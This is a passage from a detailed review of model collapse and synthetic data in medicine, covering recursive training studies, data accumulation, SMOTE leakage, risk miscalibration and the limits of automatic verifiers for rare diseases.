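R2GenGPT, which writes reports from images, was trained on real X-rays in every generation; only the reports paired with them were synthetic. Even so, by the fourth generation, fewer than 1% of its reports were unique, and its detection rate for five critical findings had fallen from 80% to 8%. False reassurance, meaning a report of "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a critical one, rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings stayed at about 20%, so the model got worse mainly by omitting real findings.

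Two physicians then edited 100 discharge summaries until they were fit for use, without knowing which generation of the model had produced each one. The summaries covered 25 patients, with one per patient from each of four generations. In this part of the study, generation 1 was trained on real summaries, and the physicians still rewrote 56.8% of its text, so the output was poor even before recursive training began. They rewrote 65.4% of generation 2's text and an average of 87.6% in generations 3 and 4. The 95% confidence interval for generation 1's figure is 46.9% to 66.7%, which includes generation 2's figure, so the decline is clear only from generation 3 onwards.

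### Figures that conflict

The paper by He and colleagues gives two different values for several of its results. The text gives a 70% drop in a combined safety score for the X-ray reports, but a caption gives 55%, which matches the caption's scores of 0.843 and 0.381. The share of X-rays that the first model called normal is 60% in one place and 40.1% in another. Somebody may have swapped the normal and abnormal labels, since 40.1% normal would leave 59.9% abnormal, or about 60%.

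The figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, are harder to reconcile. In one analysis, the detection rate falls from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of all images in which the model "detected" the condition rises from 34.2% to 95.2%. By then, the model also called 95.2% of X-rays normal. The most likely explanation is that the model repeats a stock sentence ruling out several conditions, with pneumothorax listed last. A plain search for the word would count every such sentence as a detection, so the model could mention the condition more often while finding it less often. The analysis with the falling rate did check for negation, but only in the 30 characters before the word, so it could miss a negation at the start of a long list.

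The 40.3% figure for false reassurance is also ambiguous. It is probably a share of all reports, because a model that calls 95% of X-rays normal should falsely reassure far more than 40% of patients with a critical finding. The overall decline is too large for these problems to explain, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the exact rates.

### Three attempts to stop the loss

He and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-2, starting from 5,000 X-ray reports, and on the image generator. They first mixed real reports into each generation's training data. Without any real reports, the fourth generation's perplexity on real reports was 211.5, about 39 times that of the first model. Using 25% real reports brought nearly all the benefit, lowering perplexity to 8.19, compared with 6.81 at 50% and 6.21 at 75%.

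But a model can predict real reports well and still write monotonous ones. With 25% real data, the fourth generation used only 43 different words in its own reports, compared with 62 when it had no real data. (The paper gives the first model's vocabulary as 3,611 words in one place and 6,025 in another.) Mixing in real reports also doesn't guarantee that the training data will include a rare finding. A finding that occurs in one report in 5,000 has a 78% chance of being missing from 1,250 randomly chosen real reports. But because He and colleagues drew new real reports each time, a finding missing from one round could return in the next, which was impossible in the closed loop.

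The second remedy was to generate more synthetic reports, rising to 25,000 by the fourth generation. Perplexity on real reports was even worse, at 346.6, although the results varied so much that the difference from 211.5 is uncertain. Vocabulary was slightly larger, at 84 words. With five times as many images, the generator's image quality improved by only about 10%, and 74.2% of the generated patients were male. These results are as expected from the counting argument, since a model that has lost nodules won't recover them by writing more reports.

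For the third remedy, quality filtering, He and colleagues kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured the most unusual real reports. With 25% real data, this raised the vocabulary from 43 to 93 words and barely changed perplexity. Filtering improved image quality by 40%, almost to the level reached with 50% real data and no filtering. Because the researchers changed the selection of synthetic and real reports together, we can't tell which change helped. Favouring unusual real records could also backfire, since some are unusual because they contain a mistake.

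The abstract says that mixing with filtering "effectively preserves diversity". This overstates the text experiment's result, since the best filtered model retained only 93 of several thousand words.

### What if nobody throws away the real data?

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that most studies of collapse assume each generation's output replaces all earlier data. Hospitals, however, keep their old records when they train a new model. The paper compares replacement with accumulation, in which the original data and every later synthetic dataset stay in the training set.

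They trained small language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next with replacement, but stayed level or fell with accumulation. This held for all four model sizes, up to 125 million parameters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data came from a model, but it was good and never changed. Replacement did more damage when the models chose their most likely words more often, which supports the suspicion about He and colleagues' settings.

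Gerstgrasser and colleagues also prove the difference for a simple linear model. If $E_1$ is the error after training on the original data, then in the simplest case the error after $n$ rounds is

$$E_n^{\text{replace}} = nE_1, \qquad E_n^{\text{accumulate}} \le \left(1+\tfrac{1}{4}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\cdots\right)E_1 = \tfrac{\pi^2}{6}E_1 \approx 1.64\,E_1.$$

When each round's synthetic data replace the old data, every round adds the same amount of new error. If the data accumulate instead, those added in round $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total, so their noise moves the model by about $1/i$ and adds about $1/i^2$ to the squared error. If developers discard the old data but generate ever larger synthetic sets, the error grows more slowly than with same-sized replacements but still without limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) explains that the error stays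 bounded only if every generation trains on the original real data as well.

Accumulation partly solves the problem in the rash example. If one of the 100 original records has the rash and each round adds 100 cases, that record never leaves the training set. But there is about a 10% chance that after five rounds it is still the only record with the rash, now among 600. Accumulation also keeps mistakes, so a wrong age of onset that a generator writes in the second round will still be in the training set in the tenth.

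A model can do well on average and still lose rare features. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained successive image generators, starting with photographs of celebrities' faces. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, all the generated faces eventually looked the same. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but the model no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. The error also rose over the generations, though much more slowly than when the data was replaced.

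### A dispute partly about words

Some of the same researchers later asked why the literature seemed contradictory. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in average error, error that grows without limit, and the disappearance of rare data. In one experiment they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

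Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely for large models trained on web data, because developers keep the old data, add more and filter it better. They also estimate how long total collapse would take in the counting process. The expected number of rounds until only one item is left is proportional to

$$D \times H,$$

where $D$ is the number of examples per round and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the original data are. With the amount of text now available, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

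That estimate offers a hospital little reassurance, because it covers the time until only one item remains, and the rash may vanish in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues predict that models will lose some real tail data, though they don't know how much or how quickly. They add that nobody had yet connected this loss to the choice between replacing and accumulating data. The dispute is therefore narrower than it looks, since the leading critics of the collapse story accept that some of the tail will be lost, which is the part that matters most for rare diseases.

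### Newer replies

Researchers still disagree about how well real data protect against collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study in which collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data, and another which argues that accumulating data only delays it. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Barzilai and Shamir, who show that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a model drifted steadily away from the true data when fresh real data made up 10% of each round's training data, and remained stable at 90%. Shumailov and colleagues got a good result with 10% real data, but they trained a different kind of model and reused original data.

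In a network of models that learn from each other, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing, provided that its teacher learns only from stable sources (*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, 2026). For the hospital, a generator that always starts from the same reference database is safer in this respect than one that learns from last year's generated cases, although it will repeat any mistake in the database.

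*Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) provides the most relevant new evidence because it tracks a rare class directly and uses small datasets. They trained image generators on pictures of T-shirts and bags, with bags as the rare class. Each chain ran for six rounds of training, and each round used 128 images, some fresh real ones and the rest generated by the previous model. They counted a chain as a failure if its share of typical bags, those that a classifier recognised most confidently, ended below half the true share.

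The risk of failure exceeded 20% in 15 of 16 settings where bags made up 1.25% to 12.5% of the real images and 16 to 76 of the 128 images were fresh. If 5% of the real images were bags, a round of 128 real images would contain only about six, which is close to the situation of a hospital with 20 patients. Adding fresh real data in every round is therefore not enough if the data include too few rare examples.

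A class can also keep its share of the data while its typical members become rarer. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, bags made up 20% of the real images. In each round, 72 of the 128 images were real, and the researchers added random variation to the synthetic ones. After six rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags, but typical bags had fallen to 57% of their proper share. The variation had made typical bags less typical and turned some T-shirts into images that looked vaguely like bags. Without the variation, typical bags kept 82% of their share. Similarly, a hospital might count a steady number of synthetic patients with its rare disease and not notice that more and more of them resembled patients with the common disorder.

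### Which of these conditions match a hospital?

The closed loop in He and colleagues' study is much harsher than ordinary practice because hospital records accumulate. They acknowledge that real contamination may be more gradual. AI-drafted notes also describe real patients, and doctors are supposed to correct them, so new facts keep entering the record. The study's experiment with real X-rays and synthetic reports comes closest to these conditions, but no doctor corrected the reports between rounds.

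Accumulation doesn't describe hospitals perfectly either. He and colleagues cite a survey in which 31.5% of US hospitals had built generative AI into their clinical work and another 24.7% planned to do so soon. As these systems write more notes, the share of purely human text will fall even if nobody deletes anything. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates this kind of change by adding real and synthetic data at each stage, and the real share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. A developer who trains on a fixed-size sample of recent records would see even less of the old human text. This is one reason He and colleagues want hospitals to tag AI-written text permanently.

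Full replacement is most likely when a hospital shares synthetic patients because privacy rules prevent it from sharing real ones. A developer who receives them has no real records to keep in the training data. If that developer trains a generator on the synthetic patients and shares its output, that output is two steps removed from the real data, and each step can lose an unusual form of a disease. None of these studies measures how often this happens. The danger is greatest for rare diseases, because outsiders have few other records to replace what is missing.

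### Small-language Wikipedias

A similar loop may already exist outside medicine. Pam (2025), in *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, quotes a September 2025 MIT Technology Review article about Kenneth Wehr, who had taken over the Greenlandic Wikipedia four years earlier and began by deleting almost everything on it. According to Feedbagel's *AI and Machine Translation Create Error-Ridden Wikipedia Articles in Vulnerable Languages*, people who didn't speak Greenlandic had published nearly every article, and Wehr noticed that a growing number seemed to come straight from machine translators.

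Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that an estimated 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also checked the edition in Inuktitut, a language related to Greenlandic, and estimated that more than two-thirds of pages longer than a few sentences contained machine-translated passages. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) adds that some contributors mean well but lack the expertise to judge whether their text is correct.

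These accounts document the faulty pages and the fact that developers train language tools on web text. For languages with few speakers, Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source of such text. It is reasonable to infer that the faulty pages make translation tools worse, because a small language, like a rare disease, has little correct text to outweigh the mistakes.

The complete loop, in which a machine translator learns a wrong word from Wikipedia and someone pastes that word into a new article, is also an inference. To document it, researchers would have to trace errors from a page into a translator and back, or compare two translators that differ only in whether they learned from the faulty pages. Keeping the original data would help less here than in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments, because some of these editions never had much text by fluent speakers.

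## Does multiplying rare cases help in medical practice?

Medical developers usually generate synthetic cases once and mix them with real ones, which avoids the repeated losses of recursive training. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images in Medical Diagnostic Imaging* (Folguera-Profitós, 2026) reviewed 160 studies from January 2020 to September 2025. Adding synthetic images to real ones improved classification, with median gains ranging from 4.0% in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, to 7.8% in precision.

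Gains were smaller when the model had to outline a tumour or an organ, with overlap with the correct outline improving by a median of 1.2%. Models trained on synthetic images alone generally did worse than models trained on real ones, and their overlap with the correct outline was a median of 10.2% lower.

These medians are probably too high, because only 60 of the 160 studies (38%) had a low risk of bias and researchers rarely publish methods that fail. Intharah and colleagues found that 68 of 69 papers proposing a rebalancing method, mostly for tabular data, reported that their own method performed best. The exception was the only paper with a plan registered in advance.

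### Groups with few images

*Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) gives one of the better arguments for synthetic images. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues trained diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into pictures, on lymph-node slides, chest X-rays and skin photographs, then used them to add images to groups that had few real ones. In one test on skin photographs, the training data contained at most 100 images from one sex. Synthetic images raised the detection rate for three skin cancers by 27.3% on patients like those in the training data and by 63.5% on patients from another country.

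Recolouring real slides, a simpler method, would alone have produced most of the gain. On lymph-node slides from a hospital the model had never seen, the best version was 48.5% more accurate than the plain model but only 3.2% more accurate than one trained on recoloured real slides.

The generator for skin images also learned from unlabelled photographs of the foreign patients on whom the researchers later tested the classifier. This is a legitimate advantage, and it fits Kulynych and colleagues' advice that a generator needs an outside source of information. The generator could also learn what melanoma looks like from the sex that was well represented in the data and apply it to the other, but a rare disease has no well-represented counterpart to learn from.

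In *Synthetic Generation and Latent Projection Denoising of Rim Lesions in Multiple Sclerosis*, Roberts, Dimov and colleagues (2025) studied rim lesions, patches of brain damage surrounded by iron, which are closer to a rare class. A lesion counted as a rim lesion only if two experts agreed, and 260 of the study's 7,980 lesions met that standard. Only one expert identified another 177 as rim lesions.

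When the researchers added ambiguous lesions to the training data labeled as rim lesions, the detection rate fell from 85% to 83%. They then used a generator, trained only on the agreed rim lesions, to redraw 100 of the ambiguous ones to look like clear cases. Training with the redrawn lesions raised the detection rate to 95%. The generator seems to have repaired the doubtful labels by changing the images to match them.

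The improvement means that six more of the 60 rim lesions set aside for testing were found. The other figures don't fit that test set. With 60 rim lesions and 120 others, a detection rate of 85% and the reported precision of 93% would give an accuracy of about 93%, but Roberts and colleagues report 79%. They must have calculated at least one of these measures in another way or on other lesions.

### Ten disorders behind one average

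An overall gain can hide losses for particular diseases. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, trained models to recognise ten genetic disorders from patients' faces. They used 1,289 real photographs for training and 558 for testing, with no patient in both sets. They added a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of a pool of 1,727 synthetic faces, and trained each model three times at each level.

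One model used only photographs, and its accuracy peaked at 90.2%, up from 89.2%, with half of the synthetic faces added. The other also used clinical notes, and its accuracy rose from 68.8% to 74.3% with all the synthetic faces added. The table gives the average change for each disorder, in percentage points, when Liao and colleagues added all the synthetic faces.

| Disorder | Real training photos | Synthetic photos added | Real test photos | Photo model | Photo-and-text model |
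|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornelia de Lange | 312 | 182 | 135 | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| Williams-Beuren | 191 | 186 | 82 | −0.4 | +14.6 |
| Noonan | 145 | 190 | 62 | +3.2 | +5.9 |
| Kabuki | 144 | 161 | 62 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| KBG | 125 | 187 | 54 | +3.1 | +16.0 |
| Angelman | 111 | 169 | 49 | −3.4 | −0.7 |
| Rubinstein-Taybi | 81 | 177 | 35 | −5.7 | −3.8 |
| Smith-Magenis | 71 | 166 | 31 | −4.3 | +12.9 |
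| Nicolaides-Baraitser | 68 | 168 | 29 | −2.3 | +2.3 |
| 22q11.2 deletion | 41 | 141 | 19 | +17.5 | +5.3 |

The photo model got worse on five of the ten disorders, including four of the five with the fewest real photographs. Its average accuracy across all ten still rose by 1.1 points, but only because of a large gain on 22q11.2 deletion. Average accuracy on the other nine fell by 0.7 points. The gain on 22q11.2 deletion amounts to about three more correct answers on 19 test photographs.

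The losses rest on equally few photographs. The 5.7-point drop for Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome is two photographs out of 35. But accuracy on that syndrome fell in seven of the eight comparisons, which covered two models and four amounts of synthetic data. That is harder to attribute to chance, even though the comparisons share the same test photographs. The higher average accuracy would not help a doctor who treats this syndrome.

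The gains may also be somewhat inflated. Liao and colleagues used the test photographs to choose which version of each model to keep, so they didn't measure accuracy on independent data. They found no copies of test photographs among the synthetic faces, but they couldn't rule out that the generator had learned from some of the test patients. In the photo-and-text model, real photographs appeared both with and without clinical notes, while synthetic ones never had notes, so adding synthetic faces also increased the share of photographs without notes.

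A measure of how the model groups patients would not have revealed the losses. In one run of the photo model with half of the synthetic faces, the distance between Smith-Magenis syndrome and its nearest neighbour grew by 23.9%, which would suggest an improvement. But accuracy on the syndrome, averaged over the three runs with that many synthetic faces, fell by 5.4 points.

### Synthetic patients who match nobody

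Some errors in synthetic data seem harmless. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) treated each of 12 large health datasets as a complete population. They made 6,354 versions of these datasets with different sets of variables, drew 10,000 records from each version, and trained seven kinds of generator on these samples. They called a synthetic record a hallucination if it matched no record in the population.

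The median hallucination rate was 99.1%, but hallucinations made almost no difference to the predictions of models trained on the synthetic data. For most generators, the researchers found no significant effect. In the worst case, each additional percentage point of hallucinations lowered the AUC by 0.0002, so going from none to 100% would lower it by about 0.02.

Most of these hallucinations are not medical mistakes. A plausible patient counts as a hallucination if nobody in the population has the same combination of values, and when a record has dozens of variables, nearly every combination is new. A woman with prostate cancer counts the same as that plausible patient. A hundred exact copies of the hospital's misdiagnosed patient would not count as hallucinations, because each would match a record in the database.

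The synthetic data were also worse than the real data. In one set of Californian hospital records, a tree-based model had an AUC of 0.810 when trained on real patients and a median of 0.666 when trained on synthetic ones. Neural networks usually had smaller drops in AUC. The hallucination rate explained little of these losses, so a hospital shouldn't use it to judge the quality of synthetic data, whether it's high or low.

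The result is even less reassuring for rare conditions. Pilgram and colleagues suggest that the effect is small partly because a model that learns something false about a rare category will seldom be applied to that category again. That holds across patients in general, but a model for a rare disease is built for the few patients in that category.

The harm would hardly change the AUC, which is the average, over all patients who have the outcome, of the share of patients without it whom the model ranks lower. Suppose 1,000 patients have the outcome and five of them also have a rare disease. If false records cause the model to rank those five below all the patients without the outcome, when it previously ranked them above 80% of those patients, the AUC falls by only 0.004.

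### Comparisons with copying and with doing nothing

Generators don't always work better than copying the rare cases. *Evaluating Synthetic Data Augmentation to Correct for Data Imbalance* (Wahler, Kaabachi and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of generator with plain copies and SMOTE on four clinical datasets of 130 to 2,969 patients. It repeated each comparison on 50 random splits of the data and scored the models by F1.

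No generator did significantly better than the best simple method. On data from a colon cancer trial, one of the two learning algorithms did clearly better with copied cases than with cases from any generator. On the smallest dataset, one generator improved on leaving the data unchanged, but not significantly on copying or SMOTE. The 50 splits reuse the same patients, which usually makes differences look more certain than they are. Generators still showed no significant advantage, so this result is fairly convincing for these datasets.

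This conflicts with *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*, where generated examples clearly outperformed copies on seven small datasets. The two studies used different data and methods, and neither settles what happens with a truly rare disease. The smaller class made up 22% to 38% of patients in Wahler and colleagues' datasets, compared with 1% in the hospital's.

Whether SMOTE appears to help can depend on the measure. Intharah and colleagues compared it with no rebalancing in 636 pairings of a dataset and a learning algorithm. SMOTE did better in 83.5% of them on a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of healthy patients the model clears. It did better in 49.7% on AUC and in 34.3% on a measure related to the first that takes more account of false alarms among the patients flagged. A model can score higher on the first measure by raising more alarms,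 which developers could also achieve by lowering the threshold.

Few applied studies check for this. Intharah and colleagues read 110 of them in full, and only half of those compared the model with the same model trained without rebalancing. Only nine tried a lower threshold or heavier weights on the rare class. None tested the model prospectively, on patients who arrived after it was developed. A wider search also found no study showing that SMOTE had led to better decisions about patients.

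There may be almost no evidence on individual rare diseases. In *Synthetic data in rheumatology*, Venerito, Morrone and colleagues (2026) found 228 studies of synthetic health data, of which 13 concerned rheumatic diseases. Six of those were about rheumatoid arthritis and osteoarthritis, which are common. They rated one of the 13 studies as high quality, and code was shared for only one.

### The same patient in training and test

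Some of the most impressive results in this field came from mistakenly copying rare cases before splitting the data into training and test sets. If the hospital copies each rare patient's record 100 times and then puts a random fifth of the rows in the test set, about 20 copies of each record go into the test set and about 80 stay in the training set. A model that has memorised the training rows will match the recorded diagnosis for every rare patient in the test set, and even repeating the misdiagnosis will count as correct.

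SMOTE causes a similar leak that is harder to notice. Each of the hospital's 20 real patients is a partial source for about 198 synthetic ones, and a random split would put roughly 158 of those in the training set. If the real patient is in the test set, the model has already been trained on many synthetic patients who closely resemble that one.

Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, showed how large the effect can be. They generated 10,000 records of random numbers and labelled 10% of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. A model trained after a proper split had an AUC of 0.48, about the same as guessing. When they applied SMOTE before splitting, the AUC was 0.95.

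Vandewiele and colleagues then examined research on predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the womb. Many studies had used the same public collection of 300 recordings, 38 of them from women who gave birth early, and several had reported nearly perfect predictions. The team rebuilt 11 of these studies and came close to the published results only when they multiplied the rare recordings before splitting the data into training and test sets. This gave AUCs of 0.92 to over 0.99 for the seven studies that had reported AUCs. When they split the data first, the AUCs for all 11 methods were between 0.47 and 0.62.

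Multiplying the rare recordings helped a little when done correctly, raising the AUC by 0.02 to 0.11 in all 11 cases. But the models only went from roughly chance to slightly better than chance, which is still not accurate enough to use responsibly when advising pregnant women.

The mistake still seems common. Intharah and colleagues estimate that it affects 37% of applications. In 46 of the 110 papers they read in full, the researchers had also calculated their results on rebalanced test data. Rebalancing the test data makes precision look far better than it would in a clinic, as happened with Wei and colleagues' balanced test set.

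A reader can sometimes detect the problem without access to the data. The count of correct answers must be a whole number, so a test on 38 early births and 262 others can produce only certain combinations of scores. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) uses this kind of reasoning to show that some published scores for predicting premature birth could not have come from the usual test on the original recordings.

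Even a correct split by row can leak information between the training and test sets. Roberts and colleagues studied 260 rim lesions from 92 patients and describe splitting the data by lesion, so the same patient's brain may have appeared in both sets. A generator can also leak test data if its developers train it on all the patients before setting some aside. The hospital should therefore divide its patients first, and only then copy or interpolate cases or train a generator.

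### When a 1% risk becomes 50%

Even a model that ranks patients well can give them the wrong risks. Copying every rare record $k$ times multiplies the odds of the disease by $k$. If a model would correctly give a patient the risk $p$, the same model trained on the multiplied data will ideally give

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p}.$$

With the hospital's factor of 100, a 1% risk becomes 50%, and a 5% risk becomes 84%. The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUC doesn't change. But a doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk exceeds 10% would order one for everybody whose true risk exceeds about 0.1%.

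Van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) ran simulations of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting risk. They found that copying rare cases, generating synthetic ones with SMOTE, and discarding common cases all made the models strongly overestimate the risk of the rare outcome, without ranking patients any better. Lowering the risk threshold for flagging patients would have found as many of the sick ones. Carriero and colleagues (2025) extended the simulations to other learning algorithms and found much the same.

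*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. All three kinds of rebalancing raised the Brier score, by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, while the median AUC fell by 0.01 or less.

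One dataset contained 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes. For one tree-based model, copying the rare cases left the AUC at 0.83 but raised the Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.027 to 0.162. Assigning everyone a 4% risk would have scored 0.038. The model trained on copies therefore ranked people well, but its risk estimates were much less accurate than giving everyone the same number.

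In one exception, discarding common cases improved ranking. On 3.7 million blood-sugar measurements from intensive care, it raised the AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, but the Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. A hospital that needs only a list of whom to examine first might accept that trade. Andersen and colleagues tested only complete balancing, and they caution that very small, highly imbalanced datasets could behave differently.

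Researchers disagree about how serious the damage is and whether it can be repaired. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested two tree-based methods on five public datasets and found that SMOTE increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk by only 0.009. Discarding common cases instead raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395 in the most imbalanced dataset. Adjusting the predictions afterwards removed up to 66% of the error and barely affected the ranking. But Carriero and colleagues found that such adjustments did not always work.

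The harm from SMOTE was not always small in Andersen and colleagues' data either. SMOTE worsened the Brier score from 0.067 to 0.225 for a tree-based model that predicted survival in sepsis from three facts about each patient. The harm probably depends on the data and the algorithm, so the hospital would have to measure it.

If the developers used plain copies, they can reverse the formula by dividing the predicted odds by $k$. This doesn't work for SMOTE, according to *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, because SMOTE changes what the rare class looks like as well as its size. Developers can instead compare predictions with outcomes in real patients whose data wasn't used to build the model, then adjust the predictions to fit, but with 20 patients the hospital can hardly spare any for this.

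### What a claimed gain should have to pass

A hospital that hears of a 5% gain should first check that the test patients were all real, were set aside before anyone multiplied the data or trained a generator, and had roughly the mix of conditions that the clinic sees. Testing on patients from another hospital would be better still, because it would show whether the model had learned the disease or patterns specific to one clinic.

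Developers should compare the model trained with synthetic cases against the same model trained without them, with its threshold chosen on the training patients, and against one trained with the real rare cases copied or given more weight. If the synthetic cases don't improve on those results, the generator only adds another source of mistakes. Developers should give every version the same amount of training and put the same effort into choosing its settings.

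The developers should also report each disease separately, with the number of patients behind each figure. Suppose that, of all patients with a disease, synthetic cases let a model find 15% whom it used to miss but make it miss 5% whom it used to find. The developers would need about 150 real test patients with that disease to have an 80% chance of detecting this ten-point gain at the usual significance level. If the hospital could test the model fairly on all 20 of its patients, the expected result would be three gained and one lost. Even if the synthetic cases made no overall difference, at least three of four changes would be gains 31% of the time by chance.

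Developers can make a simple first check of the predicted risks by adding them up for 1,000 new patients and comparing the total with the number who turn out to have the disease. If the risks add up to 200 and ten patients have the disease, the model overestimates the risk about twentyfold. It may still be useful for deciding whom to examine first, but nobody should give patients its risk estimates.

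## Can automatic checks stop errors before they are multiplied?

Testing a finished model on real patients can show that it has got worse, but by then the wrong examples are already in the training set. A verifier works earlier, by accepting or rejecting each example before training. How much it helps depends on the share of examples that are wrong to begin with, $p$, the share of right examples it accepts, $\phi$, and the share of wrong examples it accepts, $\psi$. Of the examples that pass, the wrong ones make up

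$$\frac{p\psi}{p\psi+(1-p)\phi}.$$

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 cases of a fairly common disease, and 200 contain a serious mistake. A verifier that accepts 95% of the right cases and 30% of the wrong ones passes 760 right cases and 60 wrong ones, so about 7% of the accepted cases are wrong. For a rare disease, 400 of the 1,000 cases might be wrong, and the verifier might accept 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. It would then pass 540 right cases and 280 wrong ones, so about 34% of the accepted cases would be wrong.

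In both examples the verifier accepts 820 of the 1,000 cases, so developers can't judge the verifier by its rejection rate. Filtering multiplies the odds that a case is wrong by $\psi/\phi$, which is 0.32 for the common disease and 0.78 for the rare one.

All three numbers tend to be worse for rare diseases. The generator was trained on less information about the disease, so it makes more mistakes. The verifier has less information to contradict mistakes such as a wrong age of onset, so it accepts more of them. It also rejects more true cases, because an unusual but real case can look like a mistake.

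The hospital will also struggle to measure these rates. If its developers test the verifier on 20 cases they know are wrong and it accepts 6, their estimate of $\psi$ is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 54%. Even if the other two numbers are the same as for the common disease, the share of wrong cases after filtering could be anywhere from 3% to 12.5%.

The formula treats the check on each case as independent, but variants of one patient's case share its errors. A verifier that misses a misdiagnosis in one variant will probably miss it in all 100. Checking the 20 seed examples first makes sense because rejecting one wrong seed keeps 100 wrong cases out of the training data. The generated cases still need their own check for errors the generator introduced.

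### How good does a verifier have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, prove that an imperfect verifier can be good enough. In their model, training on the accepted examples succeeds as long as the original error rate $p$ is below

$$p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

This is the error rate at which exactly half of the accepted examples are wrong. A model trained on unlimited accepted data matches the best possible classifier if the error rate is below this limit, and learns the opposite of the truth if it is above. The limit is 76% for the common-disease verifier and 56% for the rare-disease one. The error rate is below the limit even for the weaker verifier, so the theorem predicts that a model trained on the examples it accepts will match the best possible classifier, although 34% of those examples are wrong.

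That prediction depends on strong assumptions: the two classes are equally common, the classifier is linear, only the labels can be wrong, and the verifier judges each example independently, with the same acceptance rates for both classes. Under these conditions, correct labels outnumber wrong ones everywhere. With a rare disease, wrong labels may cluster among patients who resemble the misdiagnosed patient. They could then be the majority in that group while making up only 34% of labels overall, and the model would get those patients wrong.

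The experimental results are less clear-cut than the theorem. Feng and colleagues trained a model to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task in which a program can check every answer. The model's own answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. For 60.4% of them, at least one of 50 candidate answers was that close, but the model's confidence did not indicate which one. A new model trained on 10 million unchecked answers was worse than the model that generated them, while training on exactly checked answers nearly doubled the accuracy.

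They also tried verifiers that accepted every right answer and some of the wrong ones. The new model overtook the old one when $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, where the verifier accepted roughly 54% of the wrong answers. They call this threshold close to the generator's error rate, as the theory predicts, but that rate was about 80%. So the verifier could be more lenient than the theory suggests, perhaps because an answer that is off by 2% is still useful for training.

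In a simulation with a weaker verifier, training on about 10,000 accepted examples worked better than training on more. So a developer whose check is imperfect can't assume that generating more cases is harmless.

A more capable model isn't necessarily a better verifier either. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries and used Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, to select among them. Llama-3's selection worked about as well as choosing at random, and Llama-2's selection of its own summaries worked better. Comparing each summary with a human-written one worked best, but that requires already having the right answers.

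### Where repeated filtering leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies another problem, which developers face when they generate, filter and retrain in a loop. The paper uses linear regression, where a model estimates a set of numbers $\theta^\star$ from noisy data. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to the prediction of a fixed estimate $\theta_c$. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$.

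One round of filtering discards wild examples, which makes the new estimate less noisy, but it also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$. If the bias is small and there are enough accepted examples, the model improves. Over many rounds the pull wins. If $D_k$ is the average squared distance between the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds, then

$$D_k\le\rho^{2k}D_0+\text{sampling noise},$$

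where $\rho$ is less than 1. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise also disappears and the model ends up at $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier gets it there faster but doesn't change the destination.

Suppose a disease begins at age 10 on average, the verifier's estimate is 12, and a generator trained on a few patients first produces cases with an average of 4. The average in the generated cases rises each round, passes 10 and settles at 12. Stopping at 10 would be ideal, but the developers would need to know the true average. If the generator had started at 11, it would also have moved to 12, and its error would have doubled from one year to two.

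The analysis assumes that the data follow a linear model with one true answer, and that this answer lies within the verifier's range. It also assumes that each round after the start trains only on accepted synthetic examples. A hospital that kept its real records in the training set would probably see less drift.

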